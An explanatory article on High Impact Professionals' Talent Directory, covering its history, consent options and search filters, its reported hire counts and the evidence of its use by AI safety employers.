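# High Impact Professionals' Talent Directory and Its Use by AI Safety Employers

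## What is the Talent Directory, and how do candidates join it?

The Talent Directory is an online database of people who want to work on problems such as the risks of advanced AI, global health and animal welfare. Candidates fill in a profile, and employers search the profiles when they have a role to fill. High Impact Professionals (HIP) runs the directory. It is a small nonprofit that helps experienced professionals do more good through their work and giving. HIP came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. HIP calls an employer a "high-impact organisation" if it judges that the employer is working effectively on an important problem. By HIP's own count, the directory held more than 4,500 people at the end of 2025.

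### From workplace fundraising to recruitment

Devon Fritz and Federico Speziali founded HIP in 2021 through the incubation programme of Charity Entrepreneurship, which picks promising ideas for new charities and trains people to start them. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Presenting* (2021) lists HIP among five new charities from that year's round, with a grant of $100,000.

When High Impact Professionals introduced itself in October 2021, it wanted to reach people in EA who saw their main path to impact as lying outside their day job, such as a banker who donates a large part of their salary or a lawyer who offers free advice. Its first pilot helped such people run fundraising events at their companies, as Speziali had done at a previous employer, raising about $40,000 over two years. It planned a second pilot for "matchmaking" between professionals and organisations, but mostly to pass on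 skills and experience rather than to find people new jobs.

HIP did not steer everyone towards EA jobs because there were very few of them. It cited an estimate that between 47 and 124 applicants were turned away for each role. One commenter on the introduction described losing tens of hours to such applications and wondered whether the process could take less of applicants' time. HIP answered that people could do a great deal of good without one of these jobs.

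Charity Entrepreneurship's *High Impact Professionals* reports that, as of August 2023, the fundraising campaigns had brought in more than $280,000 in donations that would not otherwise have happened. HIP moved towards recruitment anyway. When a reader asked about its record in November 2024, HIP replied that it had tried several strategies and had come to think that extra effort achieved most when spent on moving skilled people into high-impact roles. It gave no figures for that comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how close the options were.

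The list of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum's *High Impact Professionals (organization)* page shows HIP changing direction quite abruptly. On 29 September 2022 HIP published a playbook for corporate fundraising campaigns, and the next day it offered to fill open roles at EA organisations. HIP described the offer as a trial. An employer filled in a form, rather than searching a directory, and HIP looked in its own network for candidates whom the employer "wouldn't have come across otherwise". The trial covered only fully remote positions, and HIP expected to have capacity for just a few organisations.

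In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, had promised money to many EA projects, and people who had planned their next year around a grant suddenly needed other work. The fund had also awarded HIP $320,000 that May. On 21 November, HIP announced a service for affected grantees in *A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees*. Grantees filled in a form with their background, interests and availability, and HIP added them to a list it already called a talent directory. HIP described the form as a quick stopgap and said a more general version would follow within weeks.

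At least one employer, the animated video producer Rational Animations, publicly expressed interest. It replied that it might want contractors for five kinds of work, from scriptwriting to illustration, but warned that anyone who needed a job fast should not wait for its answer. Five months later, a reader asked how many grantees had found work through the service. HIP said it did not know, because it had sent the list to many organisations but had no system for tracking the results. It thought a proper survey would take too many resources to prioritise over building new features.

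The general sign-up form followed on 22 December 2022, and the directory launched publicly on 21 April 2023. By then it had about 600 candidates, according to High Impact Professionals' *Talent Directory for EA Hiring Managers/Recruiters and Job Seekers*, and more than 20 organisations were using it. HIP opened a version that anyone could browse and a fuller, password-protected one for approved recruiters. It also set up separate lists of people who wanted to join a board, volunteer, or find collaborators for a new project.

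### Who could sign up, and what the form asked

High Impact Professionals' *Sign up for our Talent Directory* (2022) invited anyone who identified with EA and wanted to move to a high-impact organisation, with no minimum experience and no restriction to one cause. High Impact Professionals' notice on an EA opportunities board, *Sign Up for the High-Impact Talent Directory*, repeats the invitation and lists many cause areas, starting with AI safety and policy, followed by information security, biosecurity and others. The notice is also tagged for internships, fellowships, part-time roles and volunteering, so the opportunities were not limited to full-time jobs.

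HIP said it most wanted working professionals to join, because it thought them "less legible to the community", meaning harder to recognise and assess. EA employers know how to assess a recent graduate who has run a student EA group and finished a research fellowship. Someone with fifteen years in logistics may be more useful to a growing organisation, but the people hiring there have probably never met them and may not know how to judge their CV.

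This also partly answers the objection that EA employers were already turning away dozens of people for every role, so hundreds more similar applicants would not help. The directory makes sense if employers were missing a particular kind of candidate, as HIP seems to have believed.

As for the questions themselves, HIP described the general form as very similar to the one for FTX grantees, and told people who had completed the earlier form not to bother with the new one. The profiles at the April 2023 launch give a fuller picture. HIP listed:

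- the causes a candidate cared about
- years of work experience
- the amount of money and the number of staff the candidate had managed
- a LinkedIn page or CV
- time spent engaging with EA
- availability

The questions about budgets and staff suit the mid-career people HIP was looking for, since a new graduate would have little to enter there. Employers can use the question about EA to judge how familiar a candidate is with the movement's ideas, which matters much more to some organisations than to others. HIP planned to collect more information so that employers could filter in more ways, and it told candidates that supplying more would improve their chances of a match.

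The comments under the sign-up post are few and friendly. The only real question came from Kyle Smith, who asked whether there was a similar directory for people who want to join a board. Another reader suggested the EA Good Governance Project, which works on the boards of EA organisations. HIP agreed, and said its form already asked about board service and that it planned to forward interested people to that project. Four months later it had its own board directory. Nobody in the thread asked about privacy, although that was the part of the arrangement that most needed thought.

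### What candidates agreed to

The November 2022 service for FTX grantees had three levels of consent. At the first, HIP contacted the candidate about roles that looked like a good fit. At the second, HIP passed the candidate's details to partner organisations with jobs to fill. At the third, HIP published the profile on its website.

At the first level, candidates give up very little privacy, because HIP holds their information and they hear about a role before any employer hears about them. However, they only hear about a suitable role if HIP's staff spot the match.

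Sharing a profile with partners puts it in front of the people who do the hiring, and High Impact Professionals (HIP) thought this would significantly raise the chance of a match. It also means HIP no longer controls how the data is used. In the December post, HIP promised to use discretion about who received a profile, and to tell every partner to use the information only for recruiting and not to pass it on. These terms are sensible, but HIP did not say how it would check that partners followed them. The partners included other recruiting services as well as employers, so a candidate could not know in advance exactly who would read the profile.

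HIP said that publishing a profile offered "the least data privacy, but the most publicity". Any organisation could find the profile without asking HIP first, and so could anyone else, including the candidate's current boss. That risk was greatest for people who already had jobs, the group HIP most wanted to attract. A grantee whose funding had just ended had much less to lose from being seen to look for work.

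The December post described these choices as two outcomes instead of three. In the first, HIP would actively try to place the candidate, which covered both contacting them and sharing their details with partners. In the second, HIP might also publish their profile. The post leaves it unclear whether someone using the general form could accept messages from HIP but refuse to have their details shared, though the form itself may have separated the two.

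Candidates could withdraw consent to either option at any time, and HIP would then remove their information. They could also ask for corrections. HIP could easily remove a public listing, but it might not be able to recall copies that partners had already downloaded, and it didn't promise to do so.

When the directory launched in April 2023, the middle option became a password-protected version. It listed more candidates than the public version, presumably because it included people who were happy for recruiters to see their profiles but did not want to appear on the open web.

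### What a listing tells an employer

In December 2022 HIP defined the directory as "a list of all individuals who submit the form". HIP did not interview or test people, or check their references, before adding them. It did apply judgement when it searched the list for people to suggest for a particular role. A listing alone is therefore not a recommendation from HIP, and employers still have to assess candidates themselves.

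In *More Sharing of Top Candidates* (2025), Nina Friedrich of HIP describes a second way into the directory, for people who got far in another organisation's hiring round but didn't get the job. The employer sends the candidate a private link, and the candidate decides whether to use it. The employer, not HIP, vets these "Top Candidates".

The other kind belongs to graduates of HIP's Impact Accelerator Program, which people easily confuse with the directory. The accelerator is a free six-week course in which mid-career and senior professionals plan a move into high-impact work. It has its own application process, and nobody has to take it to join the directory. Unlike a job board, which lists vacancies, the directory lists candidates for employers to look through.

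HIP announced the course a week before the directory's public launch and has linked the two from the start. In its *Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals*, it promised to mark the directory entry of anyone who successfully completed the course. HIP repeated the offer in its August 2026 call, *Applications open for the Impact Accelerator Program*, describing the mark as a sign to employers that the person has taken active steps towards more impact. The mark is evidence of commitment, and perhaps of clear thinking about a career, but it is weak evidence that someone can do a given job.

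### Joining in 2026

The basic arrangement seems to have lasted. In its September 2025 overview, High Impact Professionals still described the directory as profiles of professionals looking to join high-impact organisations, with the Top Candidates as a small group within it, and mentioned no entry test for everyone else. The accelerator, by contrast, is selective. In autumn 2026 HIP, by then a team of five, advertised for a recruitment manager to choose its participants, and called that choice the step that limits how many people it can help. The directory has no similar limit, because a new profile requires almost nothing from HIP.

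The exact wording of the form is less certain, because the detailed public descriptions of its questions and consent options date from 2022 and 2023, and HIP launched a new website in 2025. Anyone signing up now should read the current terms, which may have changed.

What happens to a profile afterwards has clearly changed. In 2022, HIP's staff looked through the list when an organisation needed someone. High Impact Professionals' *Claudifying program operations at HIP*, from August 2026, describes a program that runs daily without supervision and drafts shortlists of relevant people for new roles at organisations with recruiter access, meaning permission to search the fuller version of the directory. HIP built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. A member of staff reviews each shortlist before sending it to the employer.

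The matching software partly restores HIP's original promise to actively try to place candidates, which must have become difficult to keep by hand as the list grew from hundreds of people to thousands. Candidates' old consent to searches on an employer's behalf seems to cover the software, although HIP wrote those terms long before it existed. A thin or outdated profile is probably also more of a handicap now, since the software can only match people on what they have entered.

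## How does an employer find someone through it?

Employers mostly search the directory themselves. High Impact Professionals set out the steps in September 2025, in a memo for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who lead EA organisations:

1. Request recruiter access.
2. Filter the profiles by experience, cause interests, familiarity with EA, location and other fields.
3. Check whether any Top Candidates match the filters.
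4. Contact promising people and invite them into the hiring process.
5. Tell HIP about any hire.

HIP may have no further role after it grants an employer access. The employer chooses whom to contact and does all the testing, so HIP has to ask about hires. It often hears of them only much later, and presumes that it often never does.

### Getting access

In 2023, employers who wanted more than the public directory had to apply for the password-protected version, which High Impact Professionals (HIP) called the Recruiter Portal. HIP gave no approval criteria in its launch post. Separate lists of prospective board members, volunteers and co-founders let a charity look for a treasurer, for example, without sorting through people seeking paid jobs.

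It is unclear how much of this is still available. HIP's 2025 instructions start with recruiter access and omit the public version, so an employer may not be able to find candidates without applying. Organisations seeking a volunteer now write to HIP for its "Volunteer Match Doc", which draws on people from the Impact Accelerator Program. In the memo, HIP offered no equivalent for board members or co-founders, and those lists may have lapsed.

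Approving an employer's request for access used to take a member of staff up to ten minutes, across several systems and with various edge cases to remember. By August 2026, High Impact Professionals had cut this to one click, or two in some cases. The change matters because staff tend to leave fiddly tasks until they have time, even short ones, and employers are usually already hiring when they ask for access. The software also has to work out whether an unfamiliar name belongs to a new organisation or is just a typo, a different spelling or a rename.

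### What the filters can and cannot show

HIP mentioned most of the fields below at the 2023 launch. In 2025 it mentioned location, along with experience, cause interests and familiarity with EA. The fields for staff, money and availability may have changed since 2023.

| Field | What an employer can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cause interests | Whether the candidate wants to work on AI risk, animal welfare or something else | Whether they know much about it |
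| Type and years of experience | Their line of work and rough seniority | How well they did the job |
| Staff managed | Whether they have led a team of about the right size | Whether they led it well |
| Money managed | Whether they have handled a budget like the employer's | How many of the decisions were theirs |
| Familiarity with EA | How much of the movement's thinking they have already met | Whether they agree with it, or are any good at the work |
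| Location | Time zone and likely travel | Whether they would move, or could get a visa |
| Availability | Whether they said they could start soon | Whether that is still true |

Candidates fill in all of this themselves. In early 2026, a recruiter complained in *Reforming talent acquisition processes within EA* that listings of this kind contain only "unchecked, candidate-inputted information", and said that a trusted contact's opinion matters far more than anything on a CV. The recruiter also compared HIP's directory to a shared spreadsheet, where candidates can only enter what the columns allow. HIP lets people update their profiles, which most organisations' expression-of-interest forms do not, but someone who has just found a job has little reason to do so.

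Filters can also hide good people. In the discussion of *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (Ball, 2025), a recruiter at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers, said that when hiring for past jobs she had cared more about transferable qualities such as judgement, organisation and social skills than about role-specific experience. Specific experience is much easier to write down. None of the fields HIP has named covers judgement, so an employer who wants it has to read the CVs and talk to people.

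### A hypothetical search

As a hypothetical example, an eight-person AI governance group in London needs an operations lead to run its finances, hiring and legal compliance. It filters for people who have managed at least three staff and a budget of a few hundred thousand pounds, live in a time zone within a few hours of London's, and could start within three months.

The harder choice is whether to require an interest in AI safety. That would exclude a very good operations manager who ticked only global health but might be happy to run an AI group's finances. Requiring long familiarity with EA would exclude many of the mid-career people HIP built the directory to help employers find. The group treats both as preferences and gets thirty profiles. It reads them in an afternoon and writes to twelve people, five of whom are interested. Those five take the same work test as everyone who answered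 the public advert.

One of the five is a Top Candidate because they reached the final round for an operations job at a global health charity. How much weight should the group give that?

### What a Top Candidate has shown

Top Candidates add themselves through a private link, so the employer that rejected them doesn't share any of their personal data. According to High Impact Professionals (HIP), some employers have put the link in their standard rejection email for finalists, so sharing it takes no further effort. HIP also encourages organisations to send the link to finalists from the previous six to twelve months.

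HIP argues that this saves other employers time, because someone has already found and vetted these people. A team with one vacancy can hire only one of its good finalists, and HIP thinks many of the others could soon do well elsewhere.

Sharing applicants between organisations is usually slow. In *Someone needs to fix talent in AI safety please* (2026), the director of Frame, which helps bring people into AI safety work, complained about how many steps it took to get names from another organisation's applicant pool, even when every applicant had agreed to be shared. One commenter suggested requesting access to HIP's directory. Another pointed to Talent Commons, a Kairos pilot meant to address the same problem.

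There is a decent statistical case for considering runners-up. A commenter in Ball's discussion compared hiring rounds to the SAT, the American university admissions test. The SAT has many questions and has been refined for a long time, yet the standard error of the difference between two scores on one section was about 40 to 45 points, on a scale from 200 to 800. Employers score candidates on fewer things, and more subjectively. The commenter thought that running the same hiring round five times could produce three or four different winners. If so, the runner-up may be as good as the person hired. The same noise also puts some weaker candidates in the final, so the group in London should not assume that every finalist is strong.

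Employers seem to believe that their first choice for a job is worth much more than their second. Another commenter cited a survey for the previous year's Meta Coordination Forum, in which respondents put the difference at a median of $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. Ball gave this little weight because only seven people had answered. The respondents were also probably comparing a colleague whose work they had seen with an applicant whose work they had not, which would tend to favor the colleague.

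The bigger difficulty is that the next job differs from the one the candidate was vetted for. *Reforming talent acquisition processes within EA* quotes Nina Friedrich, HIP's executive director, on a conversation between HIP, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the consultancy Good Structures about using one application process for all of them. They concluded that even for operations, a role nearly every organisation has, employers look for such different things that doing this well "would be extremely hard". The recruiter who reported this disagreed, guessing that separate processes might raise a candidate's fit with an organisation from 90% to 95%, which would not justify the time they take. Neither side offered data, but HIP would benefit if vetting carried over from one employer to another, so its doubts deserve some weight.

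In the hypothetical governance group's case, the finalist has probably shown that they can organise a payroll and keep a hiring round on schedule. The health charity is unlikely to have tested whether the finalist knows the rules on lobbying or can be discreet about conversations with officials. The group should still set its own test, but it could also ask the finalist what the earlier tests involved and, with permission, ask the charity for its notes.

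The feature therefore helps candidates less than it helps employers. *What happens after the career advice* (2026), by someone who had applied for dozens of operations jobs in six months, describes EA organisations running parallel hiring processes for similar roles and testing for overlapping skills. A Top Candidate may be easier to find, but can expect to take similar tests again. As of September 2025, HIP had not heard of anyone getting a job specifically through the feature.

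### Can an employer skip the open round?

Ball, who had applied for about 25 EA-aligned jobs in roughly six months, thought many employers could find someone through the directory. To fill a fairly senior communications role, she would take 10 to 15 people from it who were actively looking, interview a handful and make an offer. She doubted that a months-long search would find a candidate who was better by enough to justify the search.

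A hiring manager replied that even a list of top candidates is hard to sort without more screening, and called HIP "a valuable supplement but not a replacement". He added that open hiring rounds let in people nobody in the organisation's network knows. That argument applies less to the directory than to personal networks, because anyone who identified with EA could join the directory. His point about screening seems right, at least for jobs where a bad hire would be expensive.

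HIP's own hiring fits the hiring manager's view. It was running an open search when Ball wrote, and in autumn 2026 it publicly advertised four more jobs. It may well have searched the directory too, but it evidently did not think that would be enough.

In late 2024, High Impact Professionals reported that Family Empowerment Media, a global health charity, had used the directory in a hiring round for operations staff, had hired two people through it, and had called it their top source of "high-quality candidates".

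When an employer reports a hire, HIP records any time the directory saved and whether the person started earlier than they otherwise would have. HIP thinks both benefits are usually small compared with the value of the work the person then does.

### When HIP does the looking

An employer with recruiter access may now receive names without running a search, through the daily matching program that High Impact Professionals (HIP) described in August 2026. HIP's automation code cannot send email, so a staff member has to send each shortlist. HIP says this is sometimes annoying but has prevented mistakes multiple times.

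HIP did not explain how the program gets information about new roles or how it ranks people, and it gave no figures for how often a shortlist leads to an interview. The program uses the same profiles that employers can search, and the person checking the shortlist may never have met anyone on it. An employer should probably treat the shortlist as good search results from which someone has removed the obvious errors.

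80,000 Hours runs a similar but more hands-on service for organisations working on advanced AI. Hiring managers say what they want, an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 people, and a headhunter refines the results (De Santis, 2026, *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*). Even so, roughly half the people who got the jobs had never been in the database. HIP's directory is less than a third of that size and covers many causes besides AI, so an AI safety employer who relies on it alone would probably miss at least as many.

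HIP also runs a referral service, separate from the directory. An employer emails a job description, and staff suggest suitable participants from the Impact Accelerator Program, sometimes adding other strong candidates from HIP's network. Software now collects the requests, drafts the emails and keeps the records each week, but staff still decide whom to refer to which role. HIP says the automation lets it make three to four times as many referrals in about the same time.

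An employer should learn more from a referral than from a candidate's place on an automated shortlist, because HIP vets the accelerator's participants, partly with a test task that it assesses without seeing names, and then has six weeks to learn what they can do and what they want. But a round now has more than 100 participants, and volunteers lead almost all the small groups, so the person writing the referral may know the candidate only slightly. With either service, HIP may email an employer a few names, so employers would do well to ask which service the names came from.

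More changes may be coming. In a comment under the August post, Friedrich said HIP had "something exciting coming up" that would combine faster work with things it could not do before, but he gave no details. The autumn 2026 hiring post contains no news about the directory. In that post, HIP planned to grow from five people to around 14 over two years and suggested that its next new programme could be a self-guided one open to anyone. The hiring post was still the newest on Friedrich's forum profile at the start of December 2026, so the August description is HIP's latest account of how the directory works.

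## How large is it, and how many hires has HIP reported?

At the end of 2025, HIP counted more than 4,500 people and more than 290 organisations in the directory. In September 2025, it reported 22 confirmed hires, meaning hires that the employer or the candidate had told it about. These figures cover all cause areas combined. HIP has published them in separate posts, usually leaving out one or two of the numbers. A blank cell in the table means HIP gave no figure in that post.

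| When and where HIP reported it | Profiles | Organisations | Confirmed hires to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023, launch post | about 600 | over 20 | |
| November 2024, reply to a reader | | | 12 |
| January 2025, summary of 2024 | over 3,000 | 194 | |
| July 2025, job advert | over 3,500 | over 200 | almost 20 |
| September 2025, memo | over 4,000 | | 22 |
| January 2026, summary of 2025 | over 4,500 | over 290 | |

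The numbers of profiles and organisations each grew by about half during 2025. High Impact Professionals gave no newer count of profiles, organisations or hires when it described its new matching software in August 2026.

### What the counts include

The profile count includes everyone who has signed up and stayed listed, whether or not they are still looking for a job. Someone who joined in 2022 and found work in 2023 probably still counts, unless they asked HIP to remove them. HIP's totals measure the breadth of its candidate data but not the quality, and both matter to recruiters. In a 2026 job advert, 80,000 Hours called the breadth and quality of its own candidate data the biggest constraint on its headhunting team.

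The organisation count is harder to interpret because HIP has described it in different ways. At the launch, HIP wrote of organisations "using the directory". In its summary of 2024, it wrote of organisations "recruiting from" the directory. A year later, it gave a number without saying what the organisations did. The count most likely means organisations that have received recruiter access at some point. If so, a charity that ran one search in 2023 counts the same as one that searches every month. A few organisations may also appear twice under different spellings, though this probably makes little difference.

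The hire count is the most informative of the three figures and much smaller than the other two. HIP knew of 12 hires after about 19 months and of ten more about ten months later. HIP often hears about hires late, so some of the ten may have happened before November 2024, and hiring may not have sped up as much as these counts suggest.

Family Empowerment Media made two of the 22 confirmed hires, so the hires came from at most 21 organisations. More than 200 organisations were using the directory by then, so at least around nine in ten of them had no confirmed hire.

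### One hire for every 180 profiles

Dividing 22 hires by 4,000 profiles gives 0.55%, or about one hire for every 180 profiles. For several reasons, this figure is not a candidate's chance of getting a job through the directory.

Some members are no longer looking for a job, or signed up out of mild curiosity and would turn down most offers. Others found a job through an advert or a friend. About a thousand of the 4,000 profiles had been added since the start of 2025, and some of those had been listed for only a few weeks. HIP also doesn't hear about every hire.

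All of these make the odds for an active candidate better than 0.55%, but nobody outside HIP can say how much better. If, as a guess, a quarter of members were seriously looking and HIP knew of half the hires, there would be 44 hires among 1,000 active candidates, or 4.4%, which is eight times the crude ratio. Different guesses would give very different answers.

The confirmed hires also include some people who would have seen the same vacancy on a job board and got the job anyway, which is a reason to adjust the count downwards when estimating the directory's effect.

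The crude ratio of hires to profiles is still useful for tracking the directory over time. In late 2024 it was about 0.4%, based on the 12 known hires and the 3,000 profiles that HIP reported two months later. So hires have at least kept up with profiles, which would not have happened if HIP had only been adding people whom employers ignored.

A profile takes little time, so signing up is worthwhile for a candidate even if the pessimistic figure is right, but that figure doesn't justify giving up on applications elsewhere.

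### How many hires does HIP miss?

High Impact Professionals (HIP) has consistently said that its count of hires is too low. In November 2024, it expected the true number to be higher than 12 because not everyone reports back. In September 2025, it said that news of a hire often took "months or even years" to reach it.

This is believable, since employers search and hire without HIP's involvement. HIP follows its accelerator participants much more closely. It collects information during the six-week accelerator, checks in one and two months afterwards, and sends a survey at six months and a reminder every six months after that. For the directory, HIP says only that it collects data from organisations and candidates.

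Even with all that follow-up, HIP learns late about some accelerator participants' new roles. In July 2025, it reported that almost 40 of the people who took the course in 2024 had moved into high-impact roles. By September, it had counted 43 from the same year. If HIP is still learning about the moves of people it surveys regularly nine months after the year ended, it is surely missing some moves by people it doesn't survey regularly.

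In its *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours reported learning of around 181 new placements from its job board. Like HIP, it expected its totals to be too low because of delays and gaps in reporting. A job board reaches a different and probably much larger audience, so 181 is not a fair target for HIP. But 80,000 Hours also asked employers what share of their top candidates had come from the board. Among the 45 organisations with usable answers, the share was about 21%. HIP could ask its own 290 organisations the same question, which would measure some of the directory's value even when an employer hires someone else.

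A sceptic would reply that HIP has good reason to find these hires, because it uses them to help raise money. It asks employers to report them, and a couple of hundred employers is few enough to email. An organisation that has just filled a difficult role from a free database also has little reason not to report it. On this view, HIP has heard about most of the hires that mattered, and the directory doesn't produce many.

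The true number of hires is probably somewhat higher than the 22 HIP had reported as of September 2025. If HIP learns of half of all hires, the total was 44. If it learns of one in five, the total was 110, which is still under 3% of profiles. The undercount would have to be very large for the directory to be a common way to get one of these jobs.

HIP may find hires easier to trace in future. When its staff send an employer a shortlist from the matching software, they know who is on it and can ask a few months later whether those people were hired. It is unclear whether they do this.

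### Family Empowerment Media

The two hires at this global health charity are the best public example of an employer using the directory successfully. High Impact Professionals reported them in a fundraising post, where it also wrote that the directory had provided 30% of the "final-stage hires" in the charity's operations hiring round.

The meaning of "final-stage hires" is unclear. If the 30% refers to people hired, and the two staff both came from this round, the charity must have hired six or seven operations staff at once, which is possible but a lot for one round. HIP more likely meant that 30% of the finalists came from the directory, for example three out of ten. This would also fit the charity's remark that the directory was its top source of good candidates, since that remark is about the quality of the candidates rather than who was hired.

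On either reading this is a good result, because finding three of ten finalists in one free database saves a charity a lot of searching. But HIP chose the example for a fundraising appeal, so it is presumably one of the directory's best results. Family Empowerment Media's two hires also made up a sixth of the hires HIP knew about at the time.

### Results from Top Candidates

By September 2025 the directory included more than 200 Top Candidates from about 40 organisations, but HIP knew of no hire made specifically through the feature.

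High Impact Professionals gave three explanations. Most of the Top Candidates had joined only in 2025, and most of the earlier ones had come from one source, Charity Entrepreneurship. It also said that many organisations did not know the feature existed and that reports of hires arrive late.

The lack of confirmed hires among Top Candidates is weaker evidence against the feature than it may seem. If employers hired Top Candidates at the same rate as everyone else in the directory, 200 of them would have led to about one confirmed hire, with roughly a one in three chance of none. But the feature is meant to identify people who are much better prospects than the average member. If they were five times as likely to be hired, HIP should have heard of five or six hires, and hearing of none would be very surprising. Most had been listed for less than nine months, though, so even expecting five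 or six is a bit harsh.

As HIP words it, the count may also exclude some hires. An employer might find a Top Candidate through the ordinary filters without noticing the recommendation. Strong finalists also tend to find work quickly, so some had probably taken other jobs before anyone searched for them.

Four months later, in its summary of 2025, High Impact Professionals reported more use of Top Candidate nominations and "early evidence of downstream hires and fellowships". It did not say how many, or whether the evidence concerned Top Candidates or the whole directory. Top Candidates seems more likely, because the directory already had 22 hires and "early evidence" would be an odd way to describe them. The mention of fellowships is also new. A fellowship can help someone towards a job, but it is usually temporary and should be counted separately from hires.

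### How HIP puts a value on a hire

HIP also estimates how much good each hire does. In the September 2025 memo, High Impact Professionals described the calculation for career changes, which it applies to accelerator participants and directory hires alike:

1. Estimate the impact of the role over one year.
2. Adjust for the "individual counterfactual".
3. Adjust for the "program counterfactual".
4. Add up the result over 2.5 years, or over the length of the contract if that is shorter.

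HIP did not define the two adjustments in the memo. The first presumably accounts for the employer hiring someone else, and the person doing some good elsewhere, if this person had not taken the job. The second presumably accounts for the chance that the person would have got the job without HIP's help.

Suppose a charity hires an operations manager through the directory, and HIP values the work at $100,000 a year (all numbers here are invented). The charity's next choice would have done work worth $75,000 a year, and the manager would have done $5,000 worth of good in their old job, which leaves $20,000 a year. There was a 50% chance that the manager would have found the vacancy anyway, so HIP credits itself with half, or $10,000 a year. That comes to $25,000 over 2.5 years, or $10,000 for a one-year contract.

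The calculation rightly removes most of the original $100,000, but the result depends heavily on things nobody can observe. The final figure of $25,000 assumes the charity's next choice would have done $75,000 worth of work. It falls to $6,250 if that work would have been worth $90,000, and rises to $56,250 if it would have been worth only $50,000. The charity can only guess at this value because it never employed that person.

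On the funding page for High Impact Professionals' *Impact Accelerator Program*, a commenter named Tony Gao suggested that more people already want high-impact roles than there are roles, so HIP was paying to add to an oversupply. Friedrich replied that organisations still struggle to find exceptional people, especially for mid-career and senior jobs, and that the best candidate is often much stronger than the next. Friedrich added that the course encourages people to start organisations or join boards, which does not use up existing vacancies. That second point supports the accelerator more than the directory, which has to provide most of its value by filling existing jobs. The directory's value therefore depends a lot on whether the best candidate is often much stronger than the next, and Friedrich gave no data on this.

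The starting figure is uncertain too. On the same page, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda called the accelerator's early results extremely impressive, but was unsure how far he would agree with HIP's definition of "high-impact". It is difficult to put a dollar value on a year of someone's work at a malaria charity, and harder to value work on AI policy or animal welfare on the same scale, as HIP has to do.

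HIP describes the 2.5-year limit as conservative, which is true for someone who stays in the field for a decade, but it would be generous for someone who leaves a permanent job after eight months, unless HIP learns of the departure and corrects the estimate. HIP has a routine for learning of such changes among accelerator participants but has not described one for directory hires.

### The larger totals

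High Impact Professionals' (HIP's) headline results for 2025 cover all its work, not just the directory. HIP estimated more than 50 high-impact career transitions, about 70 new pledges to donate, and $2.5 million in counterfactual impact, or 16.2 times its costs. The last two figures imply costs of about $154,000, which is plausible for an organisation with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff.

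The 16.2 figure is not a reliable estimate for the directory, because HIP said that the transitions came mainly from the accelerator, and the $2.5 million includes donations from the pledges. The summary has no separate value or cost for the directory. The directory is presumably cheap to run, so it could be doing better than the average, but it could also be doing much worse.

In July 2025, High Impact Professionals (HIP) claimed more than 60 career transitions since 2023 across both programmes, with nearly 50 from the accelerator and almost 20 from the directory. The directory therefore accounted for roughly a quarter, unless many people appear in both counts. By August 2026, HIP reported that 97 (17%) of the accelerator's 569 participants had moved into high-impact careers. That is about thirty times the directory's crude ratio, but HIP selects those participants, works with them for six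 weeks and keeps following up on their progress. It also counts people who found a charity or start a company to donate the profits.

In its summary of 2025, HIP said it had removed "a small number" of previously counted career transitions that did not happen. It did not say which programme they came from, so they may include some of the directory's hires. HIP also adopted new assumptions from Giving What We Can, which runs the donation pledges, about how much the pledges are worth. Part of the difference between the $2.5 million for 2025 and the $1.8 million HIP had reported for 2024 may therefore come from the change in method.

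## How much have AI safety and governance employers used it?

Some AI safety employers have probably searched the directory, but there is very little public evidence of it. In the posts and report summaries about its results, HIP names only one employer that hired through the directory, the global health charity Family Empowerment Media. No AI safety or governance employer seems to have publicly described such a hire either.

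This is only weak evidence that no such hire has happened. Family Empowerment Media accounts for two of the 22 confirmed hires, and the other 20 could have been at any kind of employer. Even if half of the employers that hired through the directory worked on AI, there would be about an even chance that the one HIP named did not.

High Impact Professionals' summaries also do not divide the totals by cause. It did not say how many of the organisations recruiting from the directory in 2024 worked on AI. In autumn 2026, it reported more than 140 career changes across all its programmes, again as a single figure. It keeps the detailed breakdowns for its full annual reports.

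### Signs of interest

High Impact Professionals (HIP) has wanted AI safety candidates from early on. It put AI safety first among the causes in its sign-up notice and listed relevant skills such as software engineering, information security, forecasting and political work. An AI safety employer could therefore expect to find some suitable people. But HIP has not published how many members are interested in AI, or how many have any experience in it.

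People who recruit for AI safety also know about the directory. *List of databases/job boards to source promising job candidates from* (gergo, November 2024) includes it alongside several pools of AI safety talent, such as the applicants to Catalyze Impact's incubator and to the fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. gergo compiled the list for a grant application and thought others might find it useful. An editable version now has separate entries for the directory and for HIP's records of accelerator participants.

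The directory's inclusion on this list is weak evidence that employers have used it. The list has about thirty ways to find candidates, including LinkedIn adverts and a Facebook group, and few hiring managers would have time to try them all. gergo did not say which had led to hires.

### AI safety jobs that HIP credits to its accelerator

HIP credits a success story in AI policy to its Impact Accelerator Program, not the directory. Its 2024 fundraising post described a participant who had left AI safety for three years to focus on meditation. After the course, the participant got contract work with the Utah Office of AI Policy, forecasting AI risks and planning for different scenarios. They later co-founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing and deserve moral consideration. They said HIP had been pivotal in clarifying their goals and restarting their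 job search.

This person may also have had a directory profile, since HIP marks the profiles of people who complete the accelerator. But HIP says the Utah office had not previously planned to work on forecasting, so it was probably not searching a database for a forecaster. Co-founding Eleos AI was not a hire.

A hire at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, comes closer to being evidence for the directory. In *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact* (2025), an urban planning consultant in his late fifties explains how he became MATS's operations director. He had taken HIP's accelerator, and he says "a talent directory" helped his search but doesn't say how. He found vacancies mainly through the 80,000 Hours job board, and he got the MATS job by applying for it, after 50 rejections elsewhere.

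His contacts and his understanding of the field seem to have helped him most, and both are difficult to show in a directory profile. Before his MATS interview, he asked nine people from his new network for advice. He also had three references from work he had done while changing careers, and MATS's two directors already knew of the groups he had worked with. He wrote that the skills he was offering had barely changed in two years, but he now understood the field and knew people in it. An employer searching the directory two years earlier could have seen most of his management experience, but would have had much less reason to trust that he was right for an AI safety organisation.

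HIP probably counts this hire under the accelerator too. *Applications Open for the Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* (Friedrich and Wasteson Wallén, 2026) lists MATS among the organisations accelerator participants have joined.

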